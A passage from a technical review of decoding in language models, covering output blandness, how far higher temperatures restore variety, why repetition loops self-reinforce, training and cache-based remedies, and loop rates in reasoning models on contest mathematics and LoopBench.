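That contrast exaggerates the problem, because two replies to the same request will share a topic and often a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a fairer comparison from pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness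 remained after the correction. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 per cent of the replies compared time to a river.

Neither study collected human replies. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, used short stories from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts as a human baseline. They gave the same 44 prompts to ten models, then tested which of two stories had a plot more similar to that of a reference story. In the largest comparison, which relied on embeddings of themes, actions and outcomes, a human story was judged closer to a model's story than another model's was in only 9 to 17 per cent of choices. When one candidate came from the same source as the reference, it was chosen in 80 to 90 per cent of cases for most models but only 31 per cent for humans. Human annotators agreed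 with this automatic method in 82 of 100 sampled comparisons. The evidence for blandness in stories is therefore stronger than the raw similarity scores for open-ended requests suggest.

### How much variety a higher temperature restores

Blandness in GPT-2's output came largely from the decoding settings, but in chat models much of it comes from training, and a higher temperature can only partly undo that.

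In the clearest test, D K and Hatzel generated stories at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 with three versions of one model, OLMo 3 7B, saved at successive stages of its chat training. The earliest version had only learned to imitate example replies. Its self-similarity, the share of comparisons in which its own second story was judged closer, fell from 99.2 to 76.9 per cent as the temperature rose. Self-similarity hardly changed in the two later versions, which developers had also trained on preferences or with reinforcement learning. Top-p had no consistent effect on any version. The test covers one small model family and no temperature above 1.0, and its automatic judge agreed with human annotators only 77 per cent of the time.

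A comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 in a base model, which has had no chat training, reduced the diversity of its output by 11 per cent on an embedding measure. Fine-tuning the model to reason reduced it by 62 per cent. The 11 per cent probably understates the effect of temperature, because the researchers also raised top-p from 0.7 to 0.95, which lets the model sample from more tokens.

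Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues explain why temperature does so little in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a study of 14 models. The distribution typically has a few very likely tokens at the top, followed by a long tail in which sensible and senseless tokens are mixed. A higher temperature takes probability from the top and gives it to the whole tail. Their definition of diversity ignores the senseless replies and asks how evenly the model spreads its probability over the valid ones:

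$$\text{diversity} = \frac{e^{H}}{|V|}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid replies, $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over them, and $e^H$ is the effective number of replies in use. The result is 1 if all valid replies are equally likely.

Suppose that only A and B are valid in the five-token example. At temperature 0.5, the effective number of valid tokens is 1.44, and the invalid tokens together have 2 per cent of the probability. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the effective number to 1.94, close to the maximum of 2, but also increases the invalid tokens' share to 31 per cent.

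The loss of diversity also compounds over a text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if nearly all replies must be valid, diversity can be at most about $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of steps at which the model has a real choice. With ten such steps, the limit is about one thousandth. The proof assumes that token probabilities fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next and that the valid tokens come first. Real distributions are less regular, but OLMo 3 7B showed the same pattern when the researchers asked it for random digits. Every sequence of digits was valid and should have been equally likely.

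*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that a temperature applied to whole replies can produce any amount of diversity between two limits set by the model's distribution. Some temperature may therefore give the right amount of diversity, but it can still give the wrong replies.

Some experiments did find useful gains from a higher temperature. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 made sets of 15 replies more varied. Having the model think in several languages at temperature 1.0 gave about as much variety as having it think in English at 2.0. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which used models to imitate survey respondents, a low temperature made the answers to several questions collapse onto one option. A higher temperature largely fixed this but produced many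 more invalid replies, and the researchers settled on 0.9. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), another survey study, reports almost no practical change in the distribution of answers, because many prompts drew nearly the same rating at every temperature.

Raising the temperature doesn't always increase variety, either. In conversations between several models, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that the topic generally moved further at intermediate temperatures than at either extreme. At the highest setting, the conversation became less coherent, which may have kept the models from developing distinct ideas.

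Someone who gets bland text at temperature 0.2 should therefore try the developer's recommended value first, but expect only a modest improvement if the model has had extensive preference training. Changing the prompt may do more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety as measured by embeddings. However, D K and Hatzel found little improvement in the variety of plots, even when they showed models the earlier stories and asked for something as different as possible.

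### How often chat models still loop

Ordinary chat models loop far less than GPT-2 did, but some still loop under greedy decoding. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested four of these models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a reply as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least ten times, a much stricter rule than the one for GPT-2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct looped, while Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct hardly did. However, the two that looped had more room to do so, because they were allowed replies of up to 30,000 tokens, compared with 14,000 for Phi-4 and 3,000 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Reasoning models looped more than their ordinary counterparts.

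Pipis and colleagues attribute the general improvement partly to cleaner training data, citing earlier work that linked repetition in a model's output to repetition in its training texts. Compressing a model can bring the repetition back. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) examines pruned models, from which developers have removed some weights to save memory. The pruned models had a repetition rate of 26.6 per cent under greedy decoding and 5.9 per cent under sampling.

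Unusual prompts also provoke loops. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports degenerate text in 6.8 per cent of outputs when models were given no topic to write about. The rate was 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek's models and 10.3 per cent for Qwen's. Such prompts are rare in ordinary work, so these figures are better for comparing models than for estimating everyday risk. Public evidence of loops in large hosted models is mostly anecdotal. *LZ Penalty* (2025) describes loops in leading services as uncommon and documents one from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the code editor Cursor.

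### When greedy decoding is a sound choice

Greedy decoding suits short replies that the input largely determines, such as extracting a name from a contract or assigning a complaint to a category. If the model's most likely token is right, random sampling can only add errors. Greedy decoding is a poor choice for long, open-ended text, and it can't produce several different replies to the same prompt.

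The first thing to check is the developer's advice. A short task does not justify ignoring a warning like Qwen's or Google's without testing. If the developer has no objection, the next step is to test the setting on the exact version of the model that will be used, including any pruning or other compression.

The trial needs many different prompts, because running one prompt repeatedly under greedy decoding gives much the same text each time. As with rare sampler faults, it takes about 300 prompts to be fairly sure of catching a loop that affects one in a hundred. The prompts should include the longest and hardest inputs the system will receive. The trial also needs a limit on reply length because, as *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) explains, greedy decoding can continue a loop until such a limit stops it. Replies that reach the limit are the first to read, followed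 by any that repeat a long sequence many times. Short repeated phrases are weaker evidence of a loop, since tables and forms legitimately contain many.

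## Why a loop keeps going once it has started

GPT-2's loops lasted because the model gave a phrase a higher probability with each repetition, an effect researchers call self-reinforcement. As a result, a loop that one different token could have prevented may be very hard to escape a few sentences later.

### Repeating a sentence by hand

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect directly. They trained a 750-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on Wikipedia articles. Instead of waiting for the model to loop, they pasted copies of a sentence into its context, up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". For a sentence of $L$ tokens with $n$ earlier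 copies in the context, the average token probability is

$$\text{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} p(x_l \mid n \text{ earlier copies}, x_1, \dots, x_{l-1})$$

They also counted how many tokens had become more probable since the first copy, and how many of those had become the model's most likely choice, which greedy decoding would pick.

The test used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of the tokens in all three groups. All three measures rose further with more copies, then levelled off. Even a string that began "fría backed rounds Manganiello" became more probable with repetition, so the effect doesn't depend on the text making sense. People rarely repeat a sentence straight away, and such repeats made up only 0.02 per cent of the text in the Wikipedia collection.

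Repetition most strongly reinforced sentences that were probable to begin with. The probability of real sentences rose faster than that of random strings and levelled off higher. Greedy decoding tends to produce probable sentences, and it always continues the copy once the copied token is the most likely one. Random sampling produces less probable sentences and sometimes picks a token that departs from the copy.

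The researchers' remedy, DITTO, is a short extra stage of training. Half of it uses ordinary text and half uses artificial texts that repeat one sentence over and over. On the artificial texts, the penalty for a token in copy $n$ is

$$-\log\left(1 - \left|\,p_n - \lambda\, p_{n-1}\right|\right)$$

where $p_n$ is the token's probability in that copy. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty is lowest when each copy halves the probability, so a token at 0.8 in one copy should fall to 0.4 in the next. After this training, repetition lowered a sentence's probability instead of raising it. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5 to 2.9 per cent, and people preferred the new model's text to the old one's in 84 per cent of comparisons.

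Shorter repetitions were harder to remove. Four-token sequences that had already occurred still made up 22 per cent of the greedy text, compared with 1.1 per cent of human text. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ reduced the original model's rate to 1.4 per cent without retraining. Changing the decoding method was therefore easier and more effective for someone who only wanted fewer loops in open-ended text.

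### The parts of the network that copy

Each layer of a Transformer contains attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. Some of these, called induction heads, have learned to copy. When the current token has appeared before, they attend to the token that followed it and make the model more likely to write that token again. If a report has introduced someone as Marta Lindqvist, an induction head helps the model write "Lindqvist" the next time "Marta" appears. In a loop, each repetition adds another copy for the same heads to attend to.

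*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested the role of induction heads by switching them off at the point where a loop began. Models then produced fewer repetitive texts. Switching off randomly chosen heads also reduced repetition somewhat, so other heads probably contribute too, and the ones responsible are hard to select.

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that respond to loops. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. They then compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the passage first repeated with its average in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and the strongest of them grew more active as the loop continued. These neurons were most common in the last layer, with a smaller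 peak in the middle layers.

When the researchers set these neurons to zero at the start of a loop, the number of looping texts fell by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings for the method. Switching off random neurons had a smaller effect. Forcing the repetition neurons on caused loops in many texts that had not looped before. Forcing random neurons on also caused many loops, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network. In one example with the repetition neurons forced on, the model finished its current sentence and then copied text from before the intervention, which suggests that these neurons encourage copying in general rather than particular words.

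Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30 per cent of the repetition problem to these neurons. This figure may understate their part in loops, because if several components can each keep a loop going, switching off one that contributes will not end the loop.

Repetition neurons may depend partly on induction heads. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), the neurons often amplify a copying signal that comes from the heads. Hiraoka and Inui found that the two tended to occur in similar layers in Gemma-2B, but did not align strongly in Pythia-2.8B or Llama-3.2-3B.

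### Prompted and unprompted repetition

A model can start repeating itself after ordinary text, or it can continue repetition that is already in the prompt. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found evidence that these involve partly different mechanisms. They gave Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model without chat training, the opening characters of 16,000 human sentences and decoded greedily. The model fell into a loop in 82 per cent of cases. For each loop, they built a second prompt containing only the repeated passage, written out twice. The model wrote the same repeated tokens after both prompts, but only the second prompt already contained repetition.

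When a loop followed ordinary text, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the first round, and many attention heads each contributed a little. When the prompt itself was repetitive, the probability started low and rose sharply around the second round. In this case a few heads contributed most of the effect, while several others raised the probability of tokens that would have ended the loop. Two heads were active in both cases, but after ordinary text they peaked only once the context contained two copies. An unprompted loop may therefore start differently from a prompted one but later be sustained by the same copying.

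Some of the difference in confidence comes from the study's design. The researchers kept only ordinary prompts that led to a loop, and in the repetitive prompts the passage first appeared without the text that had originally made it likely. The evidence from the heads is less open to this objection, but Mahaut and Franzon measured what the heads contributed without switching any off. The survey similarly separates copying from context from a form of repetition that appears early in training and needs no repetitive prompt. In this second form, attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks.

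### Objective, data or network

None of this explains why training produces models that loop. Different researchers have attributed looping to the training objective, the training text or the network itself.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, attribute repetition to the training objective, which rewards a model for giving the actual next token a high probability. The objective scores the whole distribution, while greedy decoding uses only the top token. It is also applied to one token at a time, never to a whole generated passage. Their model favoured repetition even before it had written anything. When the context was human text, its most likely next token had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the actual next token.

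Their alternative, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for giving probability to unwanted tokens:

$$-\sum_{c \in C} \log\left(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

The set $C$ contains the tokens already in the context, except the correct next one. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the penalty, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.1. In a further stage, the model generates text, and the penalty applies to tokens in repeated sequences. In comparisons using beam search, people preferred the resulting text to the ordinary model's 82 per cent of the time.

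Unlikelihood training made loops rarer without removing self-reinforcement, so its success doesn't prove that the original training objective caused the loops. When Xu and colleagues ran their copied-sentence test on models trained this way, repeating a sentence still raised its probability. The strongest version produced almost no duplicate sentences, but its text usually had little to do with the prompt.

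Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, trace repetition to language itself. They analysed a simplified model that chooses each word based only on the word before it. When many words are likely to lead to the same next word, which they call high inflow, text will often return to that word and can then take the same path again. With greedy decoding, the simplified model loops as soon as any word recurs, because each word has only one possible successor.

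Xu and colleagues object that real models use much more context than one word. In the simplified model, the probability of the next word after "love" is the same in the hundredth copy as in the first, so that model can't reproduce self-reinforcement. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models whose probabilities vary from step to step, but only if the variation is small and random, whereas self-reinforcement is a steady change in one direction.

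Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, offer the strongest evidence for a cause in the training text. They split each of five text collections into six parts according to how repetitive the passages were, then trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output under greedy decoding, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

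In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the full text but randomly stopped the model from attending to repeated sequences during training. This repetition dropout almost eliminated repeated four-token sequences. Blocking attention to the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced their share only from 33 to 23 per cent. The table compares the three training remedies, all using greedy decoding on the same Wikipedia collection. Perplexity is measured on human text, so lower is better, but the values are comparable only within a row.

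| Training remedy | Repeated four-token sequences | Human text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood, both stages (Welleck and colleagues) | 44.2% → 5.8% | 0.6% | 25.6 → 26.7 |
| DITTO (Xu and colleagues) | 44.2% → 22.0% | 1.1% | 25.7 → 24.3 |
| Repetition dropout (Li and colleagues) | 32.6% → 2.1% | 0.3% | 22.0 → 28.3 |

Li and colleagues argue that the rival remedies also work by weakening what the model learns from repetition. Fu and colleagues had proposed merging high-inflow word pairs into single tokens. Merging only the pairs that were repeated within a passage worked about as well as merging all high-inflow pairs. Merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs made repetition worse. Li and colleagues also point out that the standard objective does not make heavy repetition inevitable, since their own model used it throughout.

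The evidence on larger models is weaker. Repetition fell steeply as Meta's OPT models grew to 6.7 billion parameters but changed little beyond that size, and the 66-billion-parameter version still repeated itself heavily. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on instructions and replies with little repetition cut the share of repeated four-token sequences from 39 to 9 per cent, while fine-tuning it on more repetitive Wikipedia text left the share at 37 per cent. But the two datasets differ in much more than repetition, so other differences may explain some of the gap.

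Repetition dropout doesn't settle the matter either, because it changes both the model's input and what the model learns to do. A model that often can't attend to earlier copies gets less practice at copying. The rise in perplexity suggests that copying is useful, and Li and colleagues found that hiding earlier mentions of a text's main subject made the model noticeably worse at predicting the next mention. The explanations are therefore compatible. Human text repeats names and topics, the training objective rewards a model for predicting them, and the network develops ways to copy. Greedy decoding can then continue the copying indefinitely.

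*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, September 2026) compares 17 existing models to test whether the training text alone determines the outcome. Vera Zúñiga gave each model two random tokens, added its most likely next token, kept only the latest two tokens and repeated the process. He then counted how many of 96 such starts ended with one token repeating forever, such as an endless series of line breaks.

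Models of similar size that had learned from the same text behaved very differently. Pythia-160M ended this way from 43 per cent of starts, and GPT-Neo-125M from 5 per cent. Larger versions showed the same contrast. Both models are Transformers, so the broad type of network doesn't explain the difference. The larger GPT-Neo models reached the line break about as often as Pythia did, but they didn't stay there.

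This is good evidence that training text and size together don't determine how a model behaves in this test. It can't show what does, because the models also differ in their tokenisers, training schedules and the order in which they saw the text. It also can't refute Li and colleagues, who changed the training and measured the effect. Vera Zúñiga compared Pythia-410M with a version trained on text with near-duplicates removed, and found almost no difference (46 and 43 per cent). However, the second model was trained on about one and a half passes through its smaller collection, which reintroduced some repetition.

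The test also differs greatly from ordinary use, because it involves no prompt or generated passage and the model receives only two tokens at a time. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens in related work, the share fell to zero in four of six models. A low score is therefore not evidence that a model won't loop, and users still have to test it on their own prompts.

### Getting out of a loop

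Whatever its cause, self-reinforcement makes a loop easier to prevent than to stop. Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token sentence under pure sampling. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the chance that the model repeats the whole sentence again is about 1 in 1,000. At 0.9 the chance is 35 per cent, and at 0.99 it is 90 per cent. Greedy decoding keeps repeating the sentence as long as each of its tokens remains the most likely choice.

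Truncation can keep the model from leaving a loop. With $p = 0.9$, nucleus sampling keeps only the loop's next token once that token has a probability of 0.9 or more, so the loop continues as it would under greedy decoding. Fu and colleagues warn that truncating without changing the temperature can make repetition worse. Their argument is based on an upper limit for repetition, not on repetition itself, but Mahaut and Franzon's experiment also suggests this. Nucleus sampling broke far fewer loops when the prompt already contained several rounds of the loop. With $p$ below 0.5, nearly all outputs still contained repetition even after only a few rounds, although the model often repeated a different passage.

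Some loops end by chance. Xu and colleagues discuss earlier work by Tianxing He and others in which models recovered from repetitive contexts under random sampling. A single token that differs from the copied sentence can end the loop, because the text after it no longer matches the earlier copies. The model is most likely to sample such a token in the first few repetitions.

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to end loops that have already started. It acts on the key-value cache, where the serving software stores its calculations for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to repeat them. In a loop, some attention heads focus on the repeated text at the end of the context. Programs that save memory by keeping only the tokens that get the most attention can then make the loop worse, because they keep the repeated text and discard the rest.

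LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for three warning signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a long run of tokens with probabilities above 0.9. If at least two appear and the repetition persists, it removes the repeated text from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older context and some recent text from outside the loop, and generation continues from there.

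The researchers tested Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B with greedy decoding on prompts designed to cause loops. Between 93.5 and 100 per cent of outputs looped with an ordinary cache, depending on the model and task, compared with between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent with LoopGuard. LoopGuard also cut replies to a little over half their length. A version that pruned the cache constantly still looped in 80 per cent of cases, so the timing of the pruning mattered. On questions about long documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6 and the ordinary cache 50.5, so the pruning did no visible harm there.

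These results are less conclusive than they look. An output counted as a loop only if it ran almost to the 2,500-token limit and fell below set thresholds for variety and compression, and LoopGuard uses the same two thresholds to decide when to act. The researchers don't report whether the replies were correct after LoopGuard broke a loop. One of the two tasks also told the model to draft, correct, expand and repeat, so some of the repetition came from following instructions. LoopGuard intervened about five times per output on average, which suggests that the models often started looping again. Its ability to break loops hasn't been tested on large models, on ordinary prompts or under random sampling.

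LoopGuard also requires control of the serving software, which customers of hosted models don't have. A simpler response is to watch the output as it arrives, stop at the first clear loop and discard everything from the first repeated passage onwards. Whoever runs the model can then resume from the remaining text with settings less prone to loops, or with a repetition penalty, which has side effects. In a chat, it makes sense to delete the looping reply before asking again. Otherwise the next prompt will contain the repetition, and in Mahaut and Franzon's tests two copies in the prompt were enough to make the model loop every time under greedy decoding.

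## Setting the temperature for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, so it has many more chances to start looping. If every token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a loop, a 500-token reply would loop about once in 200 times, and a 30,000-token reply about once in four. Reasoning models also learn from texts that restate the problem, recheck earlier steps, abandon an approach and begin again. Pipis and colleagues argue that these cyclic steps make loops more likely, and they found that raising the temperature makes loops rarer without removing their cause.

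### Loop rates on contest mathematics

Their main test covered nine open-weight reasoning models and the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model wrote 20 replies to every problem at each of six temperatures (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0), with a limit of 30,000 tokens. The researchers kept each developer's top-k and top-p settings and used no repetition penalty. They counted a reply as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. The table gives the looping rates at temperature 0 and the rates under a looser rule that they tried on six models.

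| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 64% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | – |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | – |

All nine models looped at low temperatures, and loops had largely disappeared at the higher ones. Within a family, the smaller models looped more.

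The looser rule would have made QwQ-32B's measured looping rate twelve times higher. The researchers read the extra replies it caught and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a calculation that used the same algebraic expression many times. Making the rule stricter, by requiring 60 repetitions instead of 20, had much less effect. It lowered six of the nine rates by less than five percentage points, so most of these loops were long.

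The rates at temperature 0 come from 1,200 replies per model, but they are less precise than rates from 1,200 independent replies because greedy decoding tends to produce much the same text each time a problem is repeated. QwQ-32B's 4 per cent could therefore come from as few as three problems.

Hard problems caused more loops, except in the two Phi-4 models. The researchers ranked each set of 15 problems by a model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 per cent of its replies to the hard problems and 13 per cent of its replies to the easy ones. The Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated endlessly that they were about to present it in plain text, which happened more often on problems they could solve. In a smaller test on graduate-level science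 questions, smaller models again looped more.

### Learning errors as a cause

The OpenThinker3 models were made by distillation, which trains a student model on the replies of a teacher, in this case QwQ-32B. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more than the teacher, but OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of replies and QwQ-32B in 4 per cent. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the student's extra looping to errors in learning, meaning differences between the probabilities in the training text and those the student ends up with.

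One such error makes a model avoid hard steps. Suppose that at some point in the training text the next step is an easy cyclic one, such as restating the problem, 30 per cent of the time, and the correct step forward 70 per cent of the time. The student can't distinguish the correct step from four others, each of which is correct in some context that looks the same to it. If $q_0$ is the probability it gives the cyclic step and $q_1$ to $q_5$ are those of the five candidates, its average training penalty is

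$$-0.3 \log q_0 - \frac{0.7}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \log q_i$$

This is lowest when $q_0 = 0.3$ and each of the other five is $0.7/5 = 0.14$. The student has learned the exact probability of the cyclic step but splits the rest among the other five candidates, so greedy decoding picks the cyclic step, although the training text took the correct step more than twice as often. The same choice comes up again when the chain returns to that point. With the cyclic step at 0.3, three indistinguishable candidates are enough to cause this, since each gets only about 0.23.

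OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved much like this on a problem about sorting letters into two-letter words, repeatedly restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the reply where its final loop began and had the student and teacher models each continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained a key insight. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 for the teacher and eight for the student.

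The researchers' other mechanism can cause loops even when no step is hard. When several steps are equally good, small errors bias the model towards one of them, and the bias recurs whenever the reasoning returns to a similar decision. On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again.

### The star-graph experiments

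Nobody can list every step a model could take in a real chain of thought, let alone give the correct probability of each, so Pipis and colleagues trained small Transformers on an artificial puzzle. Their star graph has five arms leading out from a root, and one arm ends at the goal. The model reads a list of the graph's connections and writes a walk from a start node, through the root, to the goal. Every step is easy to learn except the choice of arm.

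To test whether models avoid hard steps, they trained a model on walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5 per cent of tests, compared with the 20 per cent expected from picking an arm at random. It did worse than chance because it often just alternated between the start and the root. Higher temperatures shortened the loops but raised accuracy only to about chance, because the training walks never tried a wrong arm and so the model had not learned to switch arms after a reset. When the training walks sometimes explored other arms, accuracy rose from near zero at temperature 0 to 72 per cent at temperature 1.

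Loops nearly vanished when the arms were shorter and the correct arm was easier to learn. On a version of the short-armed puzzle, a 12-layer model never looped under greedy decoding, while a two-layer model returned to the start about ten times per walk and a one-layer model 53 times. This fits the higher loop rates of small models on AIME. Self-reinforcement also increased looping. When one training walk in a thousand was a pure loop, the number of returns to the start at temperature 0.2 rose from 6 to 34.

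In the test of recurring errors, each walk followed a randomly chosen arm to its end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A model that had learned these walks perfectly would give each arm a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and under greedy decoding it visited its most probable arm 12 times on average and found the goal in only 44 per cent of tests. At the positive temperatures tested, accuracy was about 99 per cent.

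The model's second choice of arm also stayed the same from one visit to the next in 60 per cent of cases. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so this preference did not come from the model copying its own earlier path. Training on walks that slightly favoured unvisited arms eliminated the greedy loops.

These experiments establish that learning errors can cause loops, but the researchers acknowledge that it is still unclear how much of the looping in real models comes from such errors. They retrained the small models after finding a fault in how they had handled padding, so earlier versions of the paper give different figures for the puzzle, but the AIME results did not change.

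### Loops that persist at temperature 1

AIME answers are short whole numbers. Tasks that require long, mechanical output are a harder test. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 such problems. Three of its seven tasks are high-precision arithmetic, such as long division to hundreds of digits. The other four require the model to keep track of a long series of steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The model is instructed to write out every step.

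The researchers distinguish numerical loops, in which repeated digits fill more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which the same sentences recur. They tested open-weight models at temperatures of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0. Each table cell gives the share of LoopBench replies that looped at each temperature, in that order. The last model listed is an ordinary chat model.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
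|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6 → 17.1 → 14.9% | 61.4 → 44.9 → 3.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 38.1 → 24.3 → 18.0% | 7.9 → 5.8 → 2.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.6 → 13.7 → 21.4% | 17.6 → 8.7 → 3.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 19.7 → 27.8 → 38.9% | 33.4 → 13.4 → 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.4 → 19.0 → 14.6% | 1.4 → 0.8 → 2.6% |

Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models, and a higher temperature removed most of them. Numerical loops affected every kind of model and often persisted at temperature 1. In Phi-4-reasoning, the frequency of numerical loops doubled as the temperature rose. Duan and colleagues suggest that a long run of similar digits fills the recent context and draws the model's attention.

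The experiment can't isolate the effect of temperature, because top-k rose with it from 5 to 15 to 30 and top-p changed too. All three settings also included a repetition penalty of 1.1. Some of the outputs counted as numerical loops may be correct answers. The researchers justify the 500-token threshold on the grounds that no problem needs more than 500 digits, but one of their printed examples is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model writes one digit per token, that answer meets the rule for a loop.

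Closed models looped less on LoopBench at their default settings. With thinking switched on, the rate was 4.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, 5.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.3 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner, 15.1 per cent for Qwen-Plus, 16.1 per cent for Doubao-Seed-1.6 and 23.4 per cent for MiMo-V2-Flash. Nearly all were numerical loops, though MiMo-V2-Flash also had statement loops in 4.9 per cent of replies. On AIME 2025, the six models produced only one loop, which came from DeepSeek-Reasoner. LoopBench's tasks were chosen because they cause loops, so its rates greatly overstate the risk in ordinary use.

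Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size or distillation, which seems to contradict the AIME results, but their own figures are more mixed. At temperature 0.1, total loop rates for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models fell from 92 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 67 per cent at 32 billion, while the three Qwen3 models looped slightly more as they got larger. Larger models probably loop less than smaller ones with similar training, but size is a poor guide when comparing different families. A newer distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, looped in 23 per cent of replies, compared with 36 per cent for Qwen3-8B. This is evidence against distillation itself being the cause, but learning errors could still be, since a distilled model that learns well would make few of them.

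Statement loops also had some warning signs. The model usually began repeating the same ideas before it repeated itself word for word, with a cluster of sentences starting with words such as "Wait" or "But". A detector that used the model's internal states flagged between 64 and 76 per cent of statement loops before they began, typically more than a thousand tokens ahead. It also flagged 24 to 34 per cent of normal replies, which is too many for it to be used to cut replies short automatically.

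### Temperature as a stopgap

Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it breaks loops without correcting the probabilities that cause them. The six-way choice above shows why. If each step is a single token, as it is in the star graph, the probabilities at temperature $T$ are

$$P(\text{cycle}) = \frac{0.3^{1/T}}{0.3^{1/T} + 5 \times 0.14^{1/T}}, \qquad P(\text{correct}) = \frac{0.14^{1/T}}{0.3^{1/T} + 5 \times 0.14^{1/T}}$$

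At $T = 0.2$ the cycle has a probability of 0.90 and the correct step 0.02. At 0.5 the probabilities are 0.48 and 0.10, and at 1 they are 0.30 and 0.14. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measures a loop's strength by the temperature at which it has an even chance of surviving a given number of cycles. For ten cycles here, that temperature is about 0.18. At 0.5 the chance of ten cycles in a row is less than 1 in 1,000, so the loop is no longer visible. But no temperature can raise the probability of the correct step above one in six, compared with 0.7 in the training text, so the model still usually takes a wrong step after it leaves the loop.

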